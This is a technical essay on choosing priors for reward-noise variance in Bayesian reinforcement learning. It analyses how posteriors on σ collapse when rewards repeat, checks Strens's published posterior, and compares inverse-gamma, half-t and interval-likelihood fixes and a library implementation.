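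The difficulty lies at large values of σ, where the exponential is close to 1 and the density falls only as σ^(−(n − 1 + k)). The area under this tail is finite only if n > 2 − k, so a uniform prior on σ (k = 0) needs three rewards before the posterior is proper. *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors* (Honda and Takemura, 2013) gives the same minimum, and four for a uniform prior on σ². It also shows that the posterior for μ is a Student-t distribution centred on x̄ with n + k − 2 degrees of freedom. The mean of this distribution exists only with more than one degree of freedom, so an agent with k = 0 needs a fourth reward before it can plan with an expected reward.

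| Prior uniform on | k | Rewards needed for a proper posterior | Rewards needed for an expected reward | Median of σ after 2, 4, 3 | Probability that σ is above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ² | −1 | 4 | 5 | undefined | undefined |
| σ | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2.10 | 11% |
| log σ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.20 | 1% |
| ψ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.08% |
| τ | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.77 | 0.005% |

All the counts assume that the rewards are not all equal. After rewards of 2, 4 and 3, an agent with a uniform prior on σ has a median estimate of about twice the sample standard deviation, and it gives σ > 10 a probability of 11 per cent although the rewards span only two units. Thompson sampling can start after three rewards because it needs a random draw from the posterior, not an average, but the draws are erratic. With these rewards, about one sampled mean in 27 is above 10. When rewards differ, then, a uniform prior on σ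 makes the agent overestimate the noise and explore too much, which is the opposite of what the survey warns about.

Nearly equal rewards cause a milder version of the problem. For any k, halving every deviation from the average halves every quantile of the posterior for σ, so a sample with misleadingly little spread makes the posterior too narrow. Three Gaussian rewards have a sample standard deviation below a tenth of σ about 1 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues note that Thompson sampling sometimes plays only inferior actions when the posterior for the best action is very narrow early on. Priors with larger k are more prone to this.

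### When every reward is the same

If S = 0, only the power law σ^(−(n − 1 + k)) remains. The area under a power law over all positive numbers is infinite whatever the exponent, so no posterior exists, and the useful question is where the infinite mass lies. With a uniform prior on σ, the answer changes with each reward:

- After one reward the density is still flat, because a single reward says nothing about spread. The infinite mass is at large σ.
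- After two equal rewards the density is 1/σ, which has infinite mass at both ends.
- After three or more equal rewards, all the infinite mass is at zero.

To turn this into probabilities, suppose that the agent's program does not consider values of σ below some small ε. For three or more equal rewards, integrating the power law gives

P(σ > t) = (ε/t)^(n − 2)

With five equal rewards and ε = 0.001, the posterior probability that σ exceeds 0.01 is 0.001. As ε goes to zero, so does the posterior probability that σ exceeds any fixed positive value. This is the sense in which the survey's statement is true.

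The next table caps σ at 1,000, so that the prior is uniform from 0.001 to 1,000 and the values in the first two rows are defined.

| Equal rewards seen | Probability that σ is above 0.01 | Probability that σ is above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 83% | 50% |
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 1% | one in a million |
| 5 | 0.1% | one in a billion |

In two steps, the agent goes from near-certainty that σ is above 1 to near-certainty that it is below 1. ε determines how certain the agent is, even though a programmer may have picked it only to avoid dividing by zero. With ε = 0.1, the probability that σ is above 1 after five equal rewards would be one in a thousand.

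An upper limit on σ makes the prior proper but does not prevent the collapse, because the infinite mass is near zero. The limit also makes the collapse happen after fewer rewards. If σ is uniform between 0 and 1,000, two equal rewards are enough, because the area under 1/σ is then infinite only near zero.

For other values of k, the exponent in the formula becomes n + k − 2. A uniform prior on log σ therefore collapses after two equal rewards, and a uniform prior on σ² after four. When the collapse takes at least two equal rewards, the same number of differing rewards would have been just enough to make the belief proper. When k is 2 or more, all of the prior's infinite mass is at zero before the agent sees any reward, so switching from a uniform prior on σ to one on ψ or τ makes the collapse worse.

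### An infinite peak after one reward

Strens's warning concerns the likelihood, which is the joint density of μ and σ when both priors are flat. After a single reward r, its height at μ = r is proportional to 1/σ. It therefore rises without limit as σ approaches zero, whatever r was. (The prior has no effect on the likelihood, strictly speaking. A uniform prior on σ merely fails to cancel the 1/σ.)

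The infinite height does not put extra probability near zero. As σ shrinks, the ridge at μ = r gets taller in proportion to 1/σ and narrower in proportion to σ, so its area stays the same. The belief about σ alone is therefore still flat after one reward, and at that point Strens's statement is true and the survey's is false.

A method that maximizes the joint density, such as maximum likelihood, would still give σ = 0 and μ = r after one reward. A second, different reward makes the peak finite but not reliable. For rewards of 5 and 5.2, the joint density with k = 0 peaks at σ = 0.1, which would put the standard error of the mean at 0.07. The full posterior under the same prior is improper, with infinite mass at large σ. The peak therefore makes the agent seem to have almost finished learning, although the two rewards do not support even a finite estimate of σ.

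*Understanding and Addressing the Unbounded "Likelihood" Problem* (Liu, Wu and Meeker, 2015) attributes such infinite peaks to using a density in place of a probability. Every real measurement is rounded, so the true likelihood of a recorded 5 is the probability of getting a value that rounds to 5. That probability cannot exceed 1, so the likelihood stays finite.

Strens's own algorithm samples from the posterior and doesn't search for its peak, so an infinite peak alone would do it little harm. It would be harmed if all the rewards for a state-action pair were equal, as they are in the Loop problem, one of the problems on which Strens tested it. In that problem, two loops of five steps each share a starting state. Every transition is deterministic, and each action in each state always gives the same reward of 0, 1 or 2. S is therefore zero for every state-action pair, however long the agent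 runs. With a uniform prior on σ, the algorithm would have had no proper posterior to sample from. Strens used a different prior, which avoids this.

### Why equal rewards are common

A designer can't safely ignore the case where two rewards are exactly equal, even though Gaussian rewards would be equal with probability zero for any σ above zero. *On the Dangers of Modelling Through Continuous Distributions* (Fernandez and Steel, 1998) explains why. Under a continuous model, every exact number has probability zero, including the ones in an ordinary dataset. Bayes' rule for such a model fixes the posterior only up to a set of samples with probability zero, and the recorded sample may be in that set. Because recorded rewards are rounded, a sample of equal values has a real chance of occurring.

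The chance of observing identical rewards can be large. Suppose that an action's rewards are Gaussian with a mean of 4 and σ = 0.3, and that a sensor rounds them to the nearest whole number. Each report is a 4 with probability 0.90, so five reports in a row are all 4 about 60 per cent of the time. The agent then concludes that the reward has no noise, when the sensor is just too coarse to show the noise.

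In reinforcement learning, identical rewards often come mainly from how the reward is defined, rather than from rounding. A programmer typically writes the reward as a short list of numbers, such as 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else, and most steps earn the same number. Even in the Chain problem, where slips make the rewards noisy, the first three rewards for the better action at the far end are all equal 52 per cent of the time.

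Work on training language models provides measurements, because groups of equal rewards waste computation in GRPO. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, Koyluoglu gives the probability that all G attempts get the same reward as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The probability that eight attempts are all right or all wrong is under 1 per cent at p = 0.5 but 43 per cent at p = 0.9, where the true standard deviation is 0.3. An untrained model with 1.7 billion parameters got all eight attempts right or all eight wrong on 51.4 per cent of the mathematics problems in Koyluoglu's pool.

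Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, found nearly as many groups with no spread in tasks that take up to 30 steps. They ran a language model on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, with eight attempts at each of 100 tasks. All eight failed on 25 tasks and all eight succeeded on 14, so 39 per cent of the groups had no spread. The share stayed around 40 per cent during a training run of 60 rounds.

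Neither paper uses a Gaussian belief with a uniform prior on σ for each task, but the figures show how often such a belief would collapse. A Beta prior would suit these binary rewards better. The rewards for a task can also stop being equal as the model changes during training. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which this happened for about 20 per cent of the queries.

### How much variety the data need

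Fernandez and Steel work out when a posterior exists for a prior proportional to 1/σ, which is k = 1. They call it a Jeffreys prior, a name that Honda and Takemura give to k = 2. For Gaussian data, the posterior exists exactly when at least two observations differ. It still exists after any number of repeated values, because S can never return to zero. A uniform prior on σ has the same condition but also needs a third observation.

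Fernandez and Steel also show that this property holds only for the Gaussian and its close relatives. A designer who expects occasional extreme rewards might replace the Gaussian with a Student-t distribution and infer its degrees of freedom from the data. With very few degrees of freedom, the t distribution has such heavy tails that it can peak sharply at one repeated value and still accommodate all the others as outliers. A posterior that existed can then cease to exist when the agent sees a repeated reward.

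Their example uses 49 daily returns from 1991 on shares in Abbey National, a British bank. Seven of the returns were exactly zero because the recorded price had not changed. With 1/7 of a degree of freedom or fewer, those seven zeros outweigh the other 42 returns, so the posterior does not exist if the prior allows values that low. Adding a tiny random amount to each price removes the exact repeats and makes the posterior proper. When Fernandez and Steel did this with the degrees of freedom fixed at such a low value, the model gave virtually all the weight to the seven near-zero returns.

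The same fix would fail in a similar way for an agent with a Gaussian model. If the agent's program adds noise of about 0.001 to five equal rewards, S is no longer zero and the posterior exists, but the estimate of σ will also be about 0.001, which is just the size of the added noise.

### When certainty is right and when it is costly

If an action gives the same reward every time, the posterior on its standard deviation should collapse to zero. One reward is enough to know the mean, and an agent that kept doubting it would waste steps on further tests. In the Loop problem, an agent that treated every observed reward as exact would be right about all of them. But equal rewards can also come from an action whose rewards vary.

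Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 100 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always gives 1. The risky action has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 22. Its first five rewards are all 0 with probability 0.95⁵ = 0.77. After those five zeros, an agent with a uniform prior on σ is certain that the mean is 0, and it takes the safe action from then on, losing 4 per step in expected reward. If its program keeps σ at or above 0.001, the agent gives a probability of about 7 in 100 billion to a mean above 1, so Thompson sampling would return to the risky action about once in 14 billion steps.

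Five zeros do not justify nearly this much confidence. Suppose an agent gives equal prior probability to just two possibilities, that the action always gives 0 or that it gives 100 with probability 1/20 and 0 otherwise. After five zeros, the probability that the action always gives 0 is only 56 per cent. It takes 58 zeros in a row to reach 95 per cent.

The cause is again that the Gaussian model can't represent rare large rewards. The only Gaussian distributions that make 100 likely have a large σ, and those would almost never produce the same number twice. Under the model, every repeated zero is therefore overwhelming evidence for a tiny σ, and therefore against a mean far from zero. Changing only the prior on σ can't correct the shape of the distribution, but a prior that keeps σ away from zero makes the problem less severe.

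False certainty does less harm when the estimate is too high. After three rewards of 10 at the far end of the Chain problem, the agent's posterior puts all its probability on a mean of 10, although the true mean is 8.4. The agent keeps taking the action, so it soon receives a reward of 2, which corrects the estimate.

A single reward of 100 from the risky action would undo the false certainty, as a reward of 10 did in the earlier example, but only if the agent stores n, x̄ and S and recomputes its belief from them. An agent that stored the limiting belief instead, with all the probability at σ = 0 and μ = 0, could never revise it, because that belief assigns zero probability to a reward of 100.

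Fernandez and Steel use a similar example to argue against accepting the limit as a posterior. The mean is known to be 0, σ has an exponential prior, and the observations are 0 and 1. An agent that sees the 1 first gets a proper posterior from the two observations. An agent that sees the 0 first and replaces its undefined posterior with the limit puts all its probability on σ = 0, and seeing the 1 can't change that. Bayesian updating is supposed to give the same answer in either order. The exponential prior is also proper, so a finite total mass doesn't prevent the problem here either.

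### Why the advice for group-level spreads is different

Statisticians often recommend a uniform prior on a standard deviation, but their good reasons apply to a different kind of standard deviation. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) considers grouped data. Each group has its own mean, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_α, and every observation adds further noise. In one example, the groups are coaching programmes for a school test at eight schools, and σ_α is the spread of the programmes' true effects. In reinforcement learning, the groups could be actions, with σ_α as the spread of their true mean rewards.

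We don't observe the group means directly, so noise within the groups could always explain a difference between two groups' averages, and the data can never rule out σ_α = 0. As σ_α approaches zero, the likelihood approaches a positive, finite value. For a single action, by contrast, as the standard deviation of its rewards approaches zero, the likelihood goes to zero if the observed rewards differ and can go to infinity if they are all equal.

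A uniform prior on log σ_α has infinite mass near zero. The likelihood stays positive there, so the posterior also has infinite mass near zero, whatever the data. A uniform prior on σ_α has finite mass near zero, so it avoids this problem, but it has infinite mass at large values and therefore needs at least three groups to give a proper posterior. A uniform prior on σ_α² needs at least four.

| Prior uniform on | Rewards of one action, not all equal | Rewards of one action, all equal | Spread of group means |
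|---|---|---|---|
| log of the standard deviation | proper from 2 rewards | collapses from 2 rewards | infinite mass at zero with any data |
| standard deviation | proper from 3 rewards | collapses from 3 rewards | proper from 3 groups |
| variance | proper from 4 rewards | collapses from 4 rewards | proper from 4 groups |

Gelman has used the uniform prior on σ_α in much applied work, but warns that it tends to overestimate σ_α. If the true σ_α comes from a uniform distribution between 0 and some limit A, an analyst who uses that distribution as the prior makes estimates that are right on average. Extending the prior from A to infinity adds only larger values, so every estimate rises and the average is too high. The error is worst with few groups, and Gelman is wary of the prior when there are only four or five. The same reasoning explains the high estimate of σ after the rewards 2, 4 and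 3.

A designer who applied Gelman's advice to the noise in a single action's rewards would therefore get the expected upward error whenever the rewards differed, but a collapse to zero whenever they were all the same. The two settings differ in whether the likelihood can grow without bound as σ approaches 0, which depends on how the agent treats a recorded number. If it treats a reward of 0 as "somewhere between −0.5 and 0.5", the likelihood stays finite at σ = 0 and the problem has the same form as Gelman's. Three equal rewards then give a proper posterior under a uniform prior on σ, but still not under the 1/σ prior. Fernandez and Steel prove that the 1/σ prior requires at least two rewards whose intervals neither overlap nor touch.

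## Priors that keep the reward variance away from zero

With a flat prior on μ, the likelihood of σ after n equal rewards grows like σ^(−(n − 1)) as σ approaches zero. A prior on σ prevents the collapse only if it falls fast enough near zero to offset that growth. If the prior density falls like σ^m, the posterior has finite mass near zero only while n is below m + 2. A prior that falls like σ¹⁰ therefore prevents the collapse for up to eleven equal rewards, but not for twelve. To prevent it for any number of equal rewards, the prior has to fall faster than every power of σ.

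### Strens's prior

Strens uses a prior that meets this condition. It has one parameter, σ0, which is the designer's guess at the spread of the rewards, and it describes the inverse standard deviation ψ = 1/σ:

f(ψ) ∝ ψ exp(−ψ²σ0²/2)

Rewriting the density in terms of the precision τ = ψ² divides it by 2ψ, which cancels the leading factor and leaves

f(τ) ∝ exp(−τσ0²/2)

This is a Gamma(1, σ0²/2) distribution, which is an exponential distribution with mean 2/σ0². Strens's prior on μ, given σ, is normal with mean μ0 and variance σ². Together, the two priors form a normal-gamma prior with κ0 = 1, a0 = 1 and b0 = σ0²/2. The earlier worked example with rewards of 2, 4 and 3 used this prior with μ0 = 0 and σ0 = 1.

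In terms of σ, the density is

f(σ) ∝ σ^(−3) exp(−σ0²/(2σ²))

Without the exponential, this would be the uniform prior on τ, which has infinite mass near σ = 0 before the agent sees any reward. Only the exponential keeps σ away from zero, because σ0² acts like a squared deviation that the agent has already observed. A designer who makes σ0 tiny so that the prior will seem neutral removes this protection.

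Strens (and later Ghavamzadeh and colleagues) writes that the prior has its maximum at σ = σ0, which is true of the density of ψ, since it peaks at 1/σ0. The density of σ peaks at σ0/√3, or about 0.58σ0, and the density of τ peaks at τ = 0, where σ is infinite. Quantiles give the same values of σ whichever parameter is used, so they are a better guide to choosing σ0. The prior median of σ is 0.85σ0, and 90 per cent of the probability lies between 0.41σ0 and 3.1σ0. The probability that σ is below a tenth of σ0 is about 2 in 10²².

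The upper tail is much heavier. The prior probability that σ exceeds 10σ0 is 0.5 per cent, and the prior mean of σ² is infinite. An untried action still has an expected reward, μ0, so the Bellman equation is defined. But an algorithm that uses the expected variance of an untried action, for instance to set an exploration bonus, would get an infinite value.

### Checking the published posterior

After n rewards with sample variance d², Strens gives the posterior

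f(ψ) ∝ ψ^(n − 1) exp(−ψ²(n d² + σ0²)/2)

followed by a normal distribution for μ with mean x̄ and variance σ²/n. Here n d² is the sum of squared deviations, S. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues repeat the formula, and so do Zhou and colleagues in their 2025 review. The exponent n − 1 does not follow from the stated prior, as a short calculation shows.

With a flat prior on μ, n rewards contribute ψ^(n − 1), the same power as in the earlier posterior for σ. The prior on ψ then contributes its own factor of ψ, so the exact posterior is

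f(ψ) ∝ ψⁿ exp(−ψ²(n d² + σ0²)/2)

The published exponent is what the data contribute by themselves, so the prior's factor seems to have been lost. With Strens's stated normal prior on μ, there is one more factor of ψ and a penalty for the distance between x̄ and μ0:

f(ψ) ∝ ψ^(n + 1) exp(−ψ²[n d² + σ0² + n(x̄ − μ0)²/(n + 1)]/2)

If the prior on μ is flat, one reward carries no information about spread, so the belief about σ should not change. At n = 1, the exact formula for a flat prior gives ψ¹, which is the same as the prior. The published formula gives ψ⁰, which wrongly raises the median of σ from 0.85σ0 to 1.48σ0.

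In all three versions, the belief about μ is a Student-t distribution, with n degrees of freedom under the published formula, n + 1 under the flat prior and n + 2 under the stated prior. The table gives the scale of this distribution for σ0 = 1 when all the rewards are equal. The last column also assumes that the rewards equal μ0.

| Equal rewards | Published formula | Exact, flat prior on μ | Exact, stated prior on μ |
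|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Compared with the flat prior, the published formula overstates the agent's uncertainty by 41 per cent after one reward, but by only 10 per cent after five. At first, the tails matter more than the scale. With one degree of freedom the t distribution has no mean, so an agent that plans with expected rewards cannot evaluate an action it has tried once, even though it could before trying it. An agent that uses Thompson sampling can still act, but 6 per cent of its sampled means will be more than 10σ0 from the one reward it has seen. The exact figure with a flat prior is 0.5 per cent.

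I don't think this is a serious flaw in the algorithm. The published formula is the exact posterior for a slightly different prior, with density proportional to exp(−ψ²σ0²/2) and a flat prior on μ. That prior also keeps the variance from collapsing to zero. The error makes the algorithm explore too much, but it fades quickly.

Strens says that μ0 only initializes the model and gets no weight after the first reward. Under Bayes' rule, the stated normal prior would always give μ0 the weight of one reward, so the flat prior is closer to what Strens intended. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe μ0 as prior knowledge about the mean but don't mention that it has no effect on their posterior. A designer who wants μ0 to affect the posterior can use the normal-gamma update instead.

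The gamma form also simplifies sampling. Strens draws σ by integrating its density numerically and using the result to convert a uniform random number into a sample. Since τ has a gamma distribution under any of the three formulas, a standard random-number generator can draw it without numerical integration.

### What the prior does with equal rewards

With S = 0 and a flat prior on μ, the posterior mean of τ is (n + 1)/σ0². The corresponding standard deviation, which is a convenient typical value for σ, is

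σ0/√(n + 1)

So σ still shrinks towards zero, but gradually. If σ0 = 1, then after five equal rewards a typical σ is 0.41 and the uncertainty about the mean is roughly 0.18. With a uniform prior on σ, the posterior would by then have all its mass at zero.

With the normal prior on μ, a μ0 far from the observed rewards inflates the estimated noise here too. If μ0 = 0 and the first five rewards are all 3, the typical σ is 1.10.

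The gradual decline suits an action that may be deterministic. Over 256 runs on the deterministic Loop problem, Strens's algorithm collected an average total reward of 377 out of a possible 400 in the first 1,000 steps and 397.5 in the next 1,000. The paper does not report the value of σ0 or compare it with other values, so the result shows only that the prior can work when S is always zero.

How well it works elsewhere depends on σ0. For example, suppose an agent chooses between the earlier risky action, which gives 100 one time in twenty and 0 otherwise, and a safe action that always gives 1. The table shows the agent's belief about the risky action after five rewards of 0, using the exact update with a flat prior on μ.

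| σ0 | Typical σ | Scale of the belief about the mean | Chance that a sampled mean is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.018 | 1 in 800 million |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 30 per cent |

With σ0 = 0.1, the prior is formally safe but useless in practice. With σ0 = 10, the agent soon tries the risky action again, but it also keeps returning to an action that always gives 0. After 20 zeros from that action, the agent still draws a mean above 1 for it about 3 per cent of the time. A designer therefore needs to know roughly how large the rewards can be, even though the uniform prior seemed to make this unnecessary.

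### Inverse-gamma priors and the size of ε

If τ has a gamma distribution, σ² has an inverse-gamma distribution. A popular default is inverse-gamma(ε, ε) with a small ε such as 0.001. This value became common through the example files of BUGS, an early program for Bayesian statistics. As ε approaches zero, the prior approaches the uniform prior on log σ.

Gelman recommends against it, after comparing three priors on the spread of effects among the eight coaching programmes, in points on the test:

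- With a uniform prior on the spread, the posterior supports a range of values below about 20 points, with a slight tail above.
- With inverse-gamma(1, 1), the prior is concentrated between 0.5 and 5, and the posterior nearly copies it.
- With inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001), the prior peaks even more sharply near zero and pulls the posterior with it.

As ε shrinks, the posterior has no proper limit, so making ε smaller doesn't make the prior more neutral.

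The problem appears only when all the rewards from a single action are equal. If they differ, S is positive and changing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 hardly matters. After five equal rewards, with a flat prior on μ, the noise estimate depends only on ε, which the designer picked as a formality. The typical σ is √(ε/(ε + 2)), which is 0.58 for ε = 1, 0.07 for ε = 0.01 and 0.02 for ε = 0.001.

The problem comes from setting both parameters of the inverse-gamma prior to the same tiny number, not from the family itself. Strens's prior is also inverse-gamma, with parameters 1 and σ0²/2. The first parameter controls how strongly the agent holds its guess about σ, and the second supplies the squared deviation that keeps σ away from zero. Brehm, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models*, likewise see no reason to make the two equal.

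### Half-Cauchy and half-t priors

For group-level spreads, Gelman prefers the half-t family, which is the positive half of a Student-t distribution centred on zero. With scale A and ν degrees of freedom, its density is

f(σ) ∝ (1 + σ²/(νA²))^(−(ν + 1)/2)

The half-Cauchy prior is the case ν = 1. It is nearly flat for σ well below A and declines slowly for σ above A. Gelman found that a uniform prior gave a posterior with an extremely long right tail when he used only three of the eight schools. A half-Cauchy prior with A = 25 removed most of that tail and barely changed the posterior over plausible values.

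A half-Cauchy prior helps in the same way when an agent's rewards differ. After rewards of 2, 4 and 3, the posterior probability that σ exceeds 10 is about 1 per cent under a half-Cauchy prior with A = 5, compared with 11 per cent under a uniform prior. The half-Cauchy prior is also proper, so the agent has a valid probability distribution over σ before it sees any rewards.

The half-t density is positive at σ = 0, so m = 0 and two equal rewards are enough to cause a collapse, compared with three under a uniform prior on all positive values. The half-t prior corrects the overestimate at large σ but doesn't prevent the collapse at zero. Replacing an inverse-gamma prior with a half-Cauchy one is therefore sound for group effects but harmful for the noise of a single action with repeated rewards.

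Brehm and colleagues compared the two families on simulated data, again for the spread of group effects. They generated 100 datasets for each setting and fitted each with 14 priors. These are some of their results for the eight-schools model:

| Prior | Average estimate when the true spread was 0.4 | Average estimate when the true spread was 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-gamma(1, 1) | 1.62 | 2.36 |
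| Inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) | 2.46 | 5.25 |
| Half-t, ν = 4, scale 1 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Inverse-gamma, centred on the true spread, ν = 10 | 0.43 | 10.50 |
| Half-t, ν = 4, scale equal to the true spread | 0.40 | 7.96 |

When the true spread was 10, the 95 per cent interval from the half-t prior with scale 1 contained it in only 5 per cent of the datasets. Getting the scale's order of magnitude right evidently mattered more than the choice of family. No designer knows the true spread in advance, so the last two rows are a best case. In most settings, Brehm and colleagues found less bias with half-t priors and shorter intervals with inverse-gamma priors.

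The half-t priors were also harder to compute with. In a model of repeated measurements on ten people, with a true spread of 0.1, every half-t prior caused the sampler to diverge from its intended path in at least 79 per cent of the datasets. Only one of the seven inverse-gamma priors caused this error, and it did so in 14 per cent of the datasets.

In a BAMDP, a half-t prior doesn't enlarge the hyperstate, because n, x̄ and S still determine the posterior. But the forecast of the next reward no longer has a simple formula, so a planner has to compute a numerical integral or run a sampler at every simulated step, which is too slow for most planners.

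### Priors that vanish at zero

A prior that gives σ = 0 a density of zero may not protect the agent for long. A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation*, describes two uses of such priors, one of which is point estimation. A gamma distribution with shape 2 has a density proportional to σ exp(−λσ), which keeps the most probable value of a group-level spread above zero. If the data strongly favour a small spread, the estimate can still be very close to zero.

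For a single action's rewards, this prior has m = 1, so the posterior collapses onto zero variance after three equal rewards instead of two. The prior corrects where the posterior peaks but not how its mass is distributed.

These priors can also speed up sampling, which can slow down when much of the posterior lies near σ = 0. The post suggests excluding zero outright and notes that a weak shape-2 gamma prior would not be enough. A hard minimum c on σ prevents the collapse to zero, but after a few equal rewards under a uniform prior, nearly all the probability lies close to c, so the choice of c determines the estimate. That is reasonable if c is the known error of a sensor, but arbitrary otherwise.

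Andrew Gelman's blog also discusses splitting a problem into a part where the variance is zero and a part where it is well above zero. This suits reinforcement learning, where many rewards are deterministic. An agent could give some probability to an action always producing the same reward and the rest to a Gaussian with substantial noise.

A continuous distribution gives probability zero to an exact repeat, so the first repeat makes the agent certain that the action is deterministic, whatever the prior odds were. The split works only if the noisy part can produce repeats. If rewards are rounded, the agent can account for the rounding and become confident at a sensible rate. Suppose that the agent starts with even odds, that the noisy version has σ = 1, and that a sensor rounds rewards to whole numbers. Two noisy rewards then match about 27 per cent of the time. After one match, the probability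 that the action is deterministic is 79 per cent, and after five equal rewards it is about 99 per cent.

### Pooling the spread across state-action pairs

Five rewards are too few to estimate the spread of one action's rewards well, but an agent may have seen hundreds of rewards from other actions. The simplest way to use them is to assume that every state-action pair has the same σ. Suppose the agent has tried 20 other pairs twice each, and the squared deviations from each pair's mean add up to 20. The common σ is then about 1, and a pair that has returned two equal rewards gets an uncertainty of about 0.7 in its mean instead of zero.

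The assumption of a common σ is often false. In a typical maze, most steps give exactly 0 and only a few state-action pairs have noisy rewards. A common σ would make the agent test the ordinary steps too often and trust its estimates of the noisy rewards too soon.

A more flexible hierarchical model gives each pair its own σ but draws all the σ's from one distribution, whose scale the agent also learns. Gelman tried this on a crop-style experiment with nine sources of variation, some measured with as little as one degree of freedom. With separate uniform priors, the posterior allowed some extremely large spreads. A shared half-Cauchy prior with a learned scale left most of the medians about the same and lowered the upper ends of the intervals.

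Gelman chose the half-Cauchy because it allows most spreads to be small and a few to be large, which also seems right for rewards. When rewards repeat exactly, however, it has the same weakness at zero. Learning a common σ0 for Strens's prior would be safer, since each pair keeps its exponential protection against zero variance as long as σ0 is positive. If every pair gave constant rewards, σ0 itself could collapse to zero, at least under a flat prior on σ0, though this would be correct in the Loop problem, where rewards are deterministic.

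Pooling makes the agent's beliefs about different parts of the environment depend on each other. A surprising reward in one part changes the estimated noise everywhere, so the agent must update more of its beliefs after every simulated reward.

### Treating a reward as an interval

Fernandez and Steel leave the prior alone and change the likelihood, treating each recorded value as an interval. If h is half the rounding unit and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a recorded reward r contributes

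Φ((r + h − μ)/σ) − Φ((r − h − μ)/σ)

Keeping the reward variance away from zero ensures that the likelihood stays finite when rewards repeat, so any proper prior gives a proper posterior. With an improper prior, we still have to check that the posterior is proper. Once it is, further observations cannot make it improper, whereas in the earlier Student-t model they could.

They compute the posterior by alternating between two random draws. They first draw exact values from inside the recorded intervals, given the current parameters, and then draw new parameters as if those values were the data. They applied this to the Abbey National share returns, treating each price as rounded to the nearest penny. When they estimated the heaviness of the tails from the data, using intervals gave almost the same results as adding tiny random amounts to the prices, because the problematic tail shapes had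 little posterior probability. When they forced the tails to be too heavy, the two methods gave very different results. With added noise, the seven near-zero returns dominated, as described earlier, and the estimated centre moved almost exactly to zero. With intervals, the centre switched between several values, which they regard as a clear warning that the model fits badly.

With this method, an agent's belief no longer depends only on n, x̄ and S, so the agent loses the simple update and has to store how often it has seen each recorded value, as with a Dirichlet prior. The method also treats rewards as rounded, and many aren't. If a programmer defines the reward for an ordinary step as 0, it is exactly 0, so an interval around it represents nothing in the environment, and the interval's width becomes another constant to tune.

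The width also limits what the agent can learn. If a sensor reports 4 every time, the mean could be 3.9 or 4.1, and more readings of 4 cannot distinguish between them. Under a uniform prior on σ, the uncertainty about the mean levels off at about a fifth of the rounding unit. That remaining uncertainty is appropriate for a coarse sensor, but it would leave an agent permanently unsure of a reward that the program defines exactly.

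### A library that plugs in the sample variance

Tianshou, an open-source library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, includes a posterior-sampling agent whose documentation cites Strens's paper. The agent's reward model is quite different from the paper's. The code computes the variance of the observed rewards and treats it as the true noise variance, rather than keeping a distribution over σ. It then draws each mean reward from a normal distribution.

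For each state-action pair the code stores a count, an average and a sum of squares. The count starts at 0.01 by default, so that the prior mean has almost no weight. After n rewards the code computes

v = (sum of squares)/(n + 0.01) − (average)²

standard deviation of the mean = 1/√[(n + 0.01)/(v + δ) + 1/s²]

where s is the prior standard deviation of the mean and δ is about 0.00000012, the spacing of single-precision numbers near 1. Its apparent purpose is to avoid division by zero.

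Suppose the prior mean is 0, s is 1 and the first five rewards are all 0. Then v is zero, only δ keeps the result positive, and the standard deviation of the mean is 0.00015. After just one reward of 0 it is already down to 0.00034, because a single number has no sample variance. In the example with the risky action, the agent would in practice never try that action again after its first reward of 0.

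If the five rewards are all 1, the standard deviation is 0.02. It is larger than for five 0s because the prior gives a small count to a mean of 0, and the rewards differ from that mean, not because the rewards are noisy. Five rewards of 10 give 0.20 for the same reason. The agent is therefore about 1,300 times less certain after five 10s than after five 0s, although the rewards are constant in both samples.

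A nonzero prior mean can break the formula because the code includes it in the average but never adds its square to the sum of squares. With a prior mean of 1, s = 1 and five rewards of 1, v is −0.002 and the code takes the square root of a negative number. The common trick of setting a high prior mean to encourage exploration can therefore make the reward model fail. A later version of Tianshou uses the same variance update. Replacing it with the normal-gamma update would fix both problems without storing more numbers.

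### When the rewards really are deterministic

Keeping σ above zero has a drawback if the true σ is zero. Ho, Singh and Guo (2026), in *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, examine this drawback for beliefs about optimal action values. Their agent tries to reach a goal with no discounting, and they assume it can compute or approximate the expected value of the next state. Each deterministic reward then gives an exact equation that the optimal values must satisfy. Every new state-action pair adds an equation, so the possible values lie on a surface with fewer and fewer dimensions.

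Standard samplers have trouble staying on such a surface. Ho and colleagues therefore treat each reward as if it had Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation ε, so the sampler can also move through points near the surface. They tested this on Deep Sea, a grid where the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right. In the five-row version, the reward is 0.03 for each step left and −0.03 for each step right, with a bonus of 1 only if the agent goes right every time.

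With ε = 0.01 and an exact posterior, the agent soon settled on the best path. With ε at 0.1 or above, it kept choosing inferior paths even after it had tried every action in every state. At 0.5 and above, every method in the comparison failed. These noise levels are large compared with step rewards of 0.03, so the agent could not distinguish the paths' total rewards.

A small ε made sampling difficult again. Ho and colleagues ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a widely used sampler, for 2,000 iterations per episode. It could not reliably find the best path at ε = 0.01, and it converged slowly at 0.1. The exact calculation succeeded at 0.01 but is feasible only in small problems.

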